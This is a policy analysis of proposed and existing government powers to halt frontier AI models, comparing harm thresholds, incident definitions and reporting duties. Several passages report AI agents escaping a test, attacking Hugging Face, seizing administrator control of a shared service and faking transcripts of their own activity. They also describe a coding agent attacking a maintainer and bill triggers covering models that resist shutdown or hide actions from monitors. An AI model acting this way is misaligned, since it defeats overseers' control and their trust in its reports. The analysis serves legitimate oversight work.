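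This power applies only to the European market, so it can't stop an American company from training a model or using it at home. Its value of e may be reasonable for a product that endangers European users, but would be very low for a model that might escape from an American laboratory. Winter and Bullock also note that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one under the Act. A developer ordered to withdraw a model might dispute whether the order covered a slightly changed version.

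In November 2026, California's government published recommendations for a narrower emergency power, which UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises. Officials could halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order when the immediate danger had passed. Developers could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect before the court ruled. The state legislature would first have to approve the plan.

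The table applies Narayanan and Kapoor's three features to these powers and to a hypothetical order against OpenAI after the July attack. The answers are matters of judgement.

| Measure | Acts on anticipated harm? | Burdens people not directly responsible? | Bypasses normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order against Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, the developer and its customers | Largely: officials acted alone and gave no detailed reasons |
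| Hypothetical order to stop the model that attacked Hugging Face | Partly, since some harm had happened | No | Depends on the law used |
| EU power to restrict or recall a model | Usually | Often | No: legislators created it in advance |
| California's proposed emergency halt | Yes | Depends on the threat | Partly: a court could review it, but only after it took effect |

The June order has all three features, so on their account it needed the strongest justification. The public knows very little about that justification. The EU and California examples show that a state can act before harm occurs and still follow a known procedure.

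The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, its terms amounted to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

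Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure problems are fixed. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

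It could still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. A court might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its rivals did.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

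These audits could produce the evidence a government would need to force a stop, but the reports go to the company's board. Under California's proposal, independent inspectors would give state regulators their unredacted findings. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill would require outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and that the department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model. If the accord's auditors have no similar duty and find a serious danger, the government might hear of it only if the company passes it on.

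## How would a harm-based trigger be set?

A law that lets a government stop an AI model over 50 deaths must also specify whether injuries count, whether the deaths must already have happened, and how large a part the model must play in causing them. It also has to define who can order the stop, what evidence they need, and when the order ends. Any of these choices can matter more than whether the threshold is 50 deaths or 10.

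Three federal proposals, none of which Congress has passed, make these choices differently. The AEGIS Act is a private draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the AI Kill Switch Act are bills that House members introduced in the summer of 2026.

### A definition borrowed from California

SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The FRONTIER Act copies most of this definition.

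The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition counts a serious injury the same as a death, and the bill doesn't define "serious". Property can be intangible, so it presumably includes data, but a fall in share value doesn't count. That exclusion is sensible, because otherwise an embarrassing news story that took 2% off the value of a $100 billion company would count as $2 billion of damage.

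The definition sets exact amounts of harm but no exact probability. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of killing 40 people, and another has a 1% chance of killing 10,000. The first can't meet the definition because 40 deaths is below the threshold. The second has a higher expected toll, 100 deaths compared with 24, but it meets the definition only if a 1% chance is "material", which the bill leaves officials and judges to decide.

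"Materially contribute" is a looser causal link than "cause". If a group could have built a weapon by itself in two years, and a model helped it finish in one, the model may have contributed materially even though it wasn't necessary. The bill excludes information that people can find in similar form from sources other than AI models. That limit would weaken the kind of defence Anthropic made in June, when it objected that rival models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. A developer could still argue that help from a rival's free chatbot is "publicly available" and so falls outside the clause on weapons.

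The Commerce Department could issue an order only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". It isn't clear whether the risk or the disaster has to be imminent. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, even if any deaths would come a year later. A developer would argue that the disaster has to be close. If testers found that a model could help design a dangerous virus, the department could act that day on the literal reading, but on the developer's reading it would have to wait until somebody was about to use the model for that purpose, which officials might never learn.

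### What Anthropic's draft would require

Politico revealed the AEGIS draft on 16 October 2026, citing three people who knew of Anthropic's lobbying, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In November, Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft, so the public knows it mainly through press reports.

The draft sets the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, and the risk must be foreseeable and imminent. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft mirrors language in California law, so it probably also requires the harm to come from a single incident.

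The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. If the reports give the full list, a model that helped somebody make nerve gas would not qualify, however many people the gas might kill. Leaving out chemical weapons would be unusual. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that all the US bills cover chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as well as biological ones.

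Anthropic's earlier proposal seems to have been broader. Its June framework set out four categories of catastrophic risk (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the framework's test as a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and a risk can be significant without being imminent. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represents the framework's proposals. Policy papers are usually worded more loosely than legal texts, so the change may not be deliberate, but "imminent" would make the power harder to use.

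Anthropic's June framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Its computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so it is stricter on this point.

A stop would still require action by an outside evaluator, then the Commerce Department, then a federal judge. The evaluator has 72 hours after completing its assessment to report a danger, and the department and the judge then need time to act. Evaluations are also periodic, so a danger could arise just after one and go unreported until the next. The company may pay the evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but if the company also chooses its evaluator, a strict one might not be hired again.

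Requiring a judge's approval protects against political abuse, because officials have to give their evidence to somebody they don't control. The standard of proof determines how well the requirement protects the public. If the judge had to find a disaster more likely than not, the government couldn't force a stop over a 10% risk of an epidemic, so the law should specify roughly how large a risk the government must prove.

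No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this clause after the June order against its models, but people without that interest also want a legal process. A commentary from the Institute for Law and AI argues that even if the June order was justified, it was a serious problem that officials had to improvise with powers that were not designed for frontier AI and gave the company "no due process". The drawback of a single route is that nobody else can act if the Commerce Department is slow or unwilling.

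The draft would also displace state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its position is consistent only if the AEGIS Act would be a strong one. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

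Anthropic may have opposed a stronger power in a proposed Senate bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl report that the three senators were close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic delayed it. The company reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek or issue injunctions, though it also pushed for companies to disclose their risks publicly. The story relies on unnamed sources, but the objection is consistent with a draft that requires officials to go to a judge.

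### An order without a judge

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce stop a model directly by issuing a provisional order after a "preliminary determination" that a catastrophic risk is imminent. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide the case. At the hearing, the department must show the company the information it relied on and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order. To extend the order, the Secretary must issue a final order that lasts 90 days and includes written findings. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

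Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional one. A judge can then set aside the final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A company could therefore lose its main product for more than six weeks without any judge considering whether the evidence was good enough. That is a heavy burden, but the government could act within hours, which it probably couldn't do under AEGIS.

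The bill also makes it harder for an emergency order to become a permanent ban. Each order must list the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the risk has gone. A company that thinks either has happened can apply to have the order lifted, and must get an answer within 14 days.

The order can cover training and internal use as well as public release. By default, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Without that rule, a developer could obey the order and still pass the same dangerous ability on to a successor.

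Under the bill, routine assessments weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The test for an emergency order does not mention benefits. Officials could therefore halt a model that was about to save thousands of lives because it had a material chance of killing 51 people. They could avoid this by restricting only the model's dangerous uses, which the bill allows.

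Like AEGIS, the bill makes this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, and it names the President as one of those officials. The limit applies only if that risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for acting. An administration that wanted to stop a company could cite another reason, such as trade policy, and argue that the limit didn't apply.

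As introduced, the bill would also bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. A power to halt a model doesn't clearly fall under any of these, so California might still be able to enact the emergency halt that its government proposed in November. But that plan relies on inspectors sending their full findings to state regulators, which looks like an audit duty. If the bill blocked that reporting, California could have the power to stop models but no good way to learn when to use it.

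This part of the bill may change. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published an outline that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast. A week later there was still no text.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it isn't passed by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

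The text before the U.S. House of Representatives allows an emergency order after any of four "covered incidents":

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

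Most news reports mention the trigger of 10 deaths, but officials might never need it, because the other three triggers require no harm. The last, pursuing an unintended goal, is extremely broad. It might cover a travel assistant that booked a hotel its user had told it not to book. The bill's own examples are much more serious, such as a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or gains access to its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The response must also be proportionate, so a wrong hotel booking couldn't justify a shutdown. Still, a narrower definition would leave less to the judgment of the head of the Department of Homeland Security.

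In another respect the bill is much narrower than the other two. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that an incident "has occurred", so the power doesn't cover a disaster that experts expect next week. It also wouldn't cover a model that could teach people to make a virus, as long as the model didn't resist shutdown, conceal anything or pursue goals of its own. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the power in the bill. The bill's rules on preparation mention a "credible risk" of an incident, but they concern the controls a company must build, not when the government can order their use.

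The harm test differs from California's in several ways. Injuries don't count, so an accident that blinded 500 people without killing anyone would have to qualify through its cost or another trigger. "Economic damages" is broader than property damage and would probably include lost sales. The model must also "cause" the harm, which may exclude cases where it only contributed.

Misuse is another difficulty, because the model's conduct must be unintended by "a developer or operator". If a criminal runs a model and tells it to attack a hospital, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the developer didn't intend the attack.

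The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. The company must also offer the system to others, and must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. An unreleased model would be outside the law, even if it was more dangerous than anything on sale. A newly released model might be outside it too, if "such technology" means that particular model. One released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the law couldn't apply to it before January 2028, and by then the company might have replaced it. Homeland Security has to update the definitions by rule every year, so it could close this gap, but fixing the bill's text would be better.

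None of the triggers applies to "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense because red-teamers attack a model on purpose to find its faults, and they would do less of it if each success could lead to a shutdown order. But a test can go wrong and harm people outside it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which suggests that the exclusion no longer applies once the environment is not controlled. It doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that an escaped agent was still part of a test.

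Homeland Security would act through its cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. It could order a company to stop running a model, cut off users or shut the model down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, with no button for the government to press. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

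The bill sets no standard of proof for deciding that an incident has occurred. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order stays in force during the Secretary's review, and the bill sets no expiry date for it or rule for lifting it. Homeland Security could therefore keep a model switched off for years without showing that it was still dangerous. The FRONTIER Act is clearly better on this point.

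Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes two main objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). One is that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The bill gives this objection some support because it allows a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and a fast attack could be over by then. But the government could still use the law to prevent a second attack by the same model.

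Thierer also objects that companies would treat the legal standard as good enough and stop competing to be safer. Any minimum standard could have this effect, so the objection alone is not a strong reason to have none. It also applies poorly to a requirement for a working off switch, because companies have little to gain from competing over how thoroughly they can shut a model down.

### Which figures can stop a model?

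California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use similar harm thresholds to define which dangers a developer must plan for and disclose, not to force a stop. A company that fails to publish its safety plan or report a serious incident can be fined, but it can keep running its model.

New York's legislature went further in 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended law dropped that ban and follows California's approach.

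| Measure | Amount of harm | Must it have happened? | Can it stop a model? | How does the order end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS draft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | No, but the risk must be imminent | **Yes**, if the Commerce Department persuades a judge | As the court decides |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same | No, but the risk must be imminent | **Yes**, by order of the Commerce Secretary | Lapses after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding |
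| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | At least 10 deaths or $100 million; three other triggers need no harm | Yes | **Yes**, by order of the Homeland Security Secretary | No expiry date |
| California's SB 53 (law) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | No | **No**: disclosure and reporting, with fines | Not applicable |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended (law) | Follows California's definition | No | **No**: disclosure and reporting, with fines | Not applicable |

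The Kill Switch Act has the lowest figures of the three federal proposals, allowing a stop after 10 deaths, but it isn't the strictest because the FRONTIER Act allows a stop before anybody has died.

### Where the numbers come from

CSIS found that US bills set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. The drafters copied from one another, so the similar numbers are not independent judgements that the threshold is right. California's vetoed 2024 bill used "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage. New York chose 100 people and $1 billion the next year, and California then chose 50 and $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act took California's figures, and Anthropic's draft appears to have done the same.

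No one seems to have published a calculation behind these figures. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, guesses that its drafters set the thresholds "as low as they think they can get away with". That is plausible, but the post gives no evidence. The News International notes that reporters considered Anthropic's figures high and that Anthropic, which the law would regulate, wrote them. The figures match a law that California had already passed, so Anthropic can't have invented them to suit itself, though it did choose to use them for a different purpose.

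At the regulators' rough figure of $10 million per life, the Kill Switch Act's two thresholds are equivalent, since 10 deaths equal $100 million. In California's law, 50 deaths equal $500 million, but the property threshold is $1 billion, twice as much. This difference might be deliberate, because money can compensate for lost property but can't bring back the dead. It might also be an accident of choosing round numbers.

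The $100 million figure has at least one precedent. The US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment counted a flood or hurricane as a national-level event if direct losses exceeded $100 million. The government used that assessment to decide which disasters the country should prepare for, so its threshold is little guide to when officials should close a product. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to the assessment.

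California's figures have the same problem. Under SB 53, a danger that counts as catastrophic costs the developer some extra pages in its safety plan. Under AEGIS, it could cost the developer its main product. The decision rule from the last section shows why one figure is unlikely to suit both. An order is worthwhile if p × e × L > C, so the loss has to be at least C ÷ (p × e). Suppose the chance of harm is 10% and the order would remove half of it:

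- Disabling one function for a week at a cost of $10 million is worthwhile if the possible loss exceeds $10 million ÷ 0.05 = $200 million.
- Withdrawing a whole model for three weeks at a cost of $2 billion is worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeds $2 billion ÷ 0.05 = $40 billion.

On these assumptions, a $1 billion threshold is too high for the small restriction and far too low for the large one. A law could set several thresholds, with a low one for brief restrictions and a much higher one for a full shutdown. The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act both allow partial restrictions, but neither ties different restrictions to different amounts of harm.

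The number also matters more if the harm must already have happened. If experts fear that a model will help someone start an epidemic, they will expect thousands of deaths, so a threshold of 10 or 50 makes no difference. They will argue about how likely the epidemic is. If officials have to wait for actual deaths, raising the threshold from "at least 10" to "more than 50" could mean waiting for 41 more people to die. So the complaint that 50 is too high is much stronger against a realised-harm trigger than against AEGIS, where the word "imminent" is probably the greater obstacle to a stop.

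### When are 6,000 losses one incident?

How a trigger defines "single incident" can matter as much as any number in it. Suppose agents running on one model break into 200 firms a day for 30 days and cost each of the 6,000 firms $200,000, for a total of $1.2 billion. Suppose also that the agents get in through four software flaws, each of which lets them into 1,500 firms.

| What counts as one incident | Largest incident | More than $1 billion? | At least $100 million? |
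|---|---|---|---|
| All the attacks by agents running on that model | $1.2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| All the attacks through one software flaw | $300 million | No | Yes |
| All the attacks on one day | $40 million | No | No |
| The attack on one firm | $200,000 | No | No |

A judge could therefore treat the same events as one catastrophe or as 6,000 minor crimes, depending on how they read "single incident". The Kill Switch Act's harm test refers instead to the system's "conduct", which makes it easier to add the losses together, though a company could still argue that each break-in was separate conduct.

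The kind of loss matters too. Suppose $120,000 of each firm's loss was missed sales and $80,000 was damaged or stolen property. Under the FRONTIER Act, perhaps only the property counts, which comes to $480 million across the 6,000 firms. The attack would then fall short of the threshold even if everyone agreed that it was one incident. Under the Kill Switch Act, the whole $1.2 billion would probably count as economic damage.

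Insurers have long fought over what counts as one event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they disputed whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center were one insured occurrence or two, with billions of dollars at stake. The answer differed between insurers because their policies were worded differently. Whoever drafts a harm-based trigger should therefore define what counts as one event before any harm happens.

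A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, is fairly easy to count as one incident, since all the damage comes from one release. Agents are harder, because they may choose targets separately and use different methods but still share a cause, such as a fault in the model's training. If each victim were counted as a separate incident, a model that did moderate damage to a huge number of people would never reach the threshold. That would be a bad rule for AI in particular, because a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model at once.

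Adding up all the harm a model does has the opposite problem. Suppose hospitals use a model in 10 million treatments a month, and its errors seriously injure one patient per million treatments. It would injure 10 people a month and pass a threshold of 50 in the sixth month, even if doctors without it would have injured 20 a month. A running total counts against widely used products unless the law compares the harm with the amount of use and with the harm people would have caused otherwise.

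A reasonable compromise would treat harms as one incident if they come from the same fault or coordinated campaign and fall within a fixed period, such as 90 days. The 6,000 break-ins would then count together if officials could show that one fault in the model led to all of them. The law could use a running total of unrelated harms to start an investigation, but not to stop the model. This definition of an incident would still be difficult to apply in advance, because an evaluator who warns of a future attack can't know how many flaws the agents will use or how many days they will need. The more the definition depends on such details, the less useful it is in a foreseeable-risk trigger.

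To show that 6,000 losses had the same cause, officials would need detailed records of what the agents did. The Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve a model's weights and operating data, but only once it has received an emergency order. The government can issue that order only after deciding that a covered incident took place.

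## Would a harm-based trigger fire in time?

None of the incidents that leading AI developers had disclosed by early November 2026 caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts. A trigger that requires harm on that scale would not have fired for any of them. A trigger based on expected harm might have done better, depending on the details of each case.

### Three incidents

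Two incidents besides the July attack on Hugging Face make useful tests. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download software, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. In the other incident, the attackers were human. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign.

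The answers in the table are judgements, and "uncertain" marks those that depend on missing facts or a disputed reading of the law.

| Question | Hugging Face | RubyGems | Spying with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it outside testing? | **Uncertain:** it began in a hacking test but reached another company's servers | **Uncertain:** it depends on what OpenAI had set the agents to do | Yes, the hackers were using a commercial product |
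| Was the system offered to third parties? | Mostly no: about 95% of the agents ran on an internal model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two days before the attack | **Uncertain:** it depends on which model the agents ran on | Yes |
| Was there death or physical damage? | None known | None known | None known |
| Was a risk of more than 50 casualties foreseeable? | Probably not: the agents wanted information about a test | Probably not: deaths would have needed several further steps | **Uncertain:** sabotage of infrastructure could kill people, but these hackers were spying |
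| Could officials have stopped the model under the AEGIS draft or the FRONTIER Act? | Probably not | Probably not | **Uncertain:** they would have had to show that a disaster was imminent |
| Could they have done so under the AI Kill Switch Act? | Probably not: the bill excludes unreleased models and structured testing | **Uncertain:** the same exclusions might apply | **Uncertain:** Anthropic didn't intend the spying, but the hackers did |

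Officials could also have relied on the $1 billion threshold for property damage. In the RubyGems case, that would have been easier to argue than the 50-casualty threshold, because somebody with stolen credentials might tamper with software that thousands of companies use. Officials would still have had to show that such an attack was close.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have let the government shut down the model that most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on, because OpenAI never offered that model to anyone. Yet the bill's sponsors introduced it in response to that attack, and *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the two together. The agents' conduct also seems to fit two of the bill's triggers, since they pursued a goal that OpenAI hadn't intended and some of them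 faked the transcripts of their own activity.

Better wording would not have been enough in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

Some serious harms would fall below the threshold even if officials predicted them. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that under Anthropic's draft, the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that fraud carried out with AI wouldn't count at all. This is a fair criticism of the power to block a model, but victims could still sue, because Anthropic says its draft preserves liability under state common law.

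### Would anyone have had to report them?

Before any trigger can work, the government has to learn what happened. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office. The definition covers four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights;
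- serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI points out that, read literally, the attack on Hugging Face was none of these. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The agents took over servers and copied private code but didn't break any machines. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI products with a specific purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT.

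The European Commission's guidelines reduce the problem by counting a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident. One of their examples is a model copying itself out of a secure environment, so LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading makes sense, since the duty exists to tell regulators about dangerous models, but the guidelines don't bind a court.

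It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The attack probably came under the Act because it involved Sol, which OpenAI had just put on sale. OpenAI's internal model alone might not have created a duty to report, so a similar attack by unreleased models could go unreported.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but not the RubyGems incident. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. European regulators may therefore learn of an attack only if the developer interprets its reporting duty broadly.

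California's SB 53 has similar gaps. Developers have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls even if nobody has been harmed, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer can easily dispute. LawAI recommends making observable events reportable when they occur, whether or not harm follows. These would include an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls.

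### A framework that does not always wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues designed a test for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response. Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

1. **Cause:** was AI a causal factor?
2. **Scope:** do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it was military?
3. **Immediate triggers:** did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's systems, or did the developer lose control of it?
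4. **Pattern:** does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. **Harm:** what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread:** does containing the incident require countries to cooperate?
7. **Irreversibility:** has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
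8. **Near miss:** did a narrowly avoided harm reveal a weakness that other developers or countries share?

Any immediate trigger leads to the strongest result, "escalate", even without confirmed harm, as does cross-border harm at Level 4 or above. An "alert" means governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. None of these results requires a company to stop.

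In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado justify immediate triggers on the grounds that there may be little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole chain of events. A developer may notice that a user got help with a weapon but never learn whether the user built it, and the police may find the weapon without knowing which model helped. World Health Organization rules deal with a similar problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

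Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten incidents:

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Claude Code for spying | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at peak | Escalate | Severe when judged as a pattern |
| Researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for agents | Alert | Near miss |
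| About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Severe when judged as a pattern |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
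| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence paid for fake news made with AI | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian-linked network planted false stories in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The framework can therefore respond to harms that no single event would reveal. But Gomez and colleagues both designed it and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. There is no independent list of right answers to check their judgments against. The severity scale also didn't work as written for the images and the ChatGPT cases. Both scored only Level 3 in each category of harm, so assessors had to decide that harm across several categories was severe overall.

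The immediate triggers are also open to dispute. None of the three obviously describes spying with a commercial coding tool, so the assessors presumably read one of them broadly. They did not treat the agent that attacked a maintainer as a loss of control, although nobody knew who was running it. Because the question about cause comes first, the framework excluded the ricin plot while AI's role was still unconfirmed, which may be when an early warning is most useful.

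The July attack came after this study, but the framework seems well suited to it. Around 4–6 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service. If that counted as losing control, it would have met the condition for the immediate trigger about a week before the agents attacked Hugging Face. But the trigger would have worked only if OpenAI had recognised the event and reported it at once, and its handling of the June alert makes that doubtful.

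For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend looking for abnormal changes in the rate. Banks already do this with fraud, which never stops completely, by setting a tolerance and acting when losses exceed it. If the share of users showing signs of psychosis doubled after a model's release, regulators would have a reason to investigate that model. Regulators would first need developers to measure those signs in the same way, but developers currently use different categories.

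### When the outcome cannot be undone

The forum post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to defining a banned system as whatever could lead to human extinction. It argues that a rule based only on the final outcome can't be enforced until that outcome has happened, and after extinction nobody would be left to enforce it. The post contrasts this with nuclear agreements, which set limits on things inspectors can measure, such as 8 kg of plutonium.

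The objection holds for triggers that require realised harm, but it is too strong for triggers based on foreseeable risk. A court could in principle apply a "could lead to extinction" trigger before anyone had died, because it requires only a possibility.

A trigger that waits for deaths would work particularly badly in an epidemic. Suppose a model helps someone release a virus that kills 1% of the people it infects, three weeks after infection, and that total infections double every three days. By the tenth death, about 1,000 people must have been infected three weeks earlier. Infections have since doubled seven times, to about 128,000, so roughly 1,300 people will die even if nobody else catches the virus. Raising the threshold from 10 deaths to 50 delays the trigger by a week, and by then about 6,400 deaths are unavoidable. Shutting the model down would not slow the virus at either threshold.

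A realised-harm trigger works better when harm builds up slowly and comes from the running model itself, because stopping the model then stops the harm. If a medical system gave a fatal dose once a month, stopping it after ten deaths would prevent further deaths, though waiting for ten would still be a poor safety standard.

Gomez and colleagues break irreversibility into four questions: whether people can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical systems, and restore society to its earlier state. After the July attack, Hugging Face shut the agents out and could replace its stolen passwords. But nobody can be sure of erasing every copy of stolen code, so even this fairly small incident may have been partly irreversible. Theft of model weights would be much worse, because ordering the developer to stop wouldn't affect the thief's copy.

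A foreseeable-risk trigger could force a stop before any of this happened, but people would then argue about what counts as proof. Suppose that after July, officials wanted to show that the same model might kill more than 50 people in its next large test. Its agents would have to escape again, reach a system that lives depend on, and damage it badly enough to kill that many people. One expert puts the chances of these steps at 10%, 5% and 2%, for a total risk of 1 in 10,000. Another says 50%, 20% and 10%, or 1 in 100. We can't tell from the July records which expert is right, because the agents never attempted the last two steps. Officials might call a 1 in 100 risk "material", and the company would cite the 1 in 10,000 estimate.

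A trigger that requires harm to be "imminent" can still fire too late. By the time officials can show that someone is about to release a virus, that person may have had the model's help months earlier, and stopping the model would not prevent the attack. The requirement works better for an attack that needs the model to keep running, because switching the model off could interrupt it.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, saying a court should be able to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards if an independent evaluator's assessment supports this. That would be easier to prove, because an evaluator can test capabilities and safeguards now without predicting when anyone will die. If this is what Anthropic wants, its draft should require proof of both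 and drop the word "imminent".

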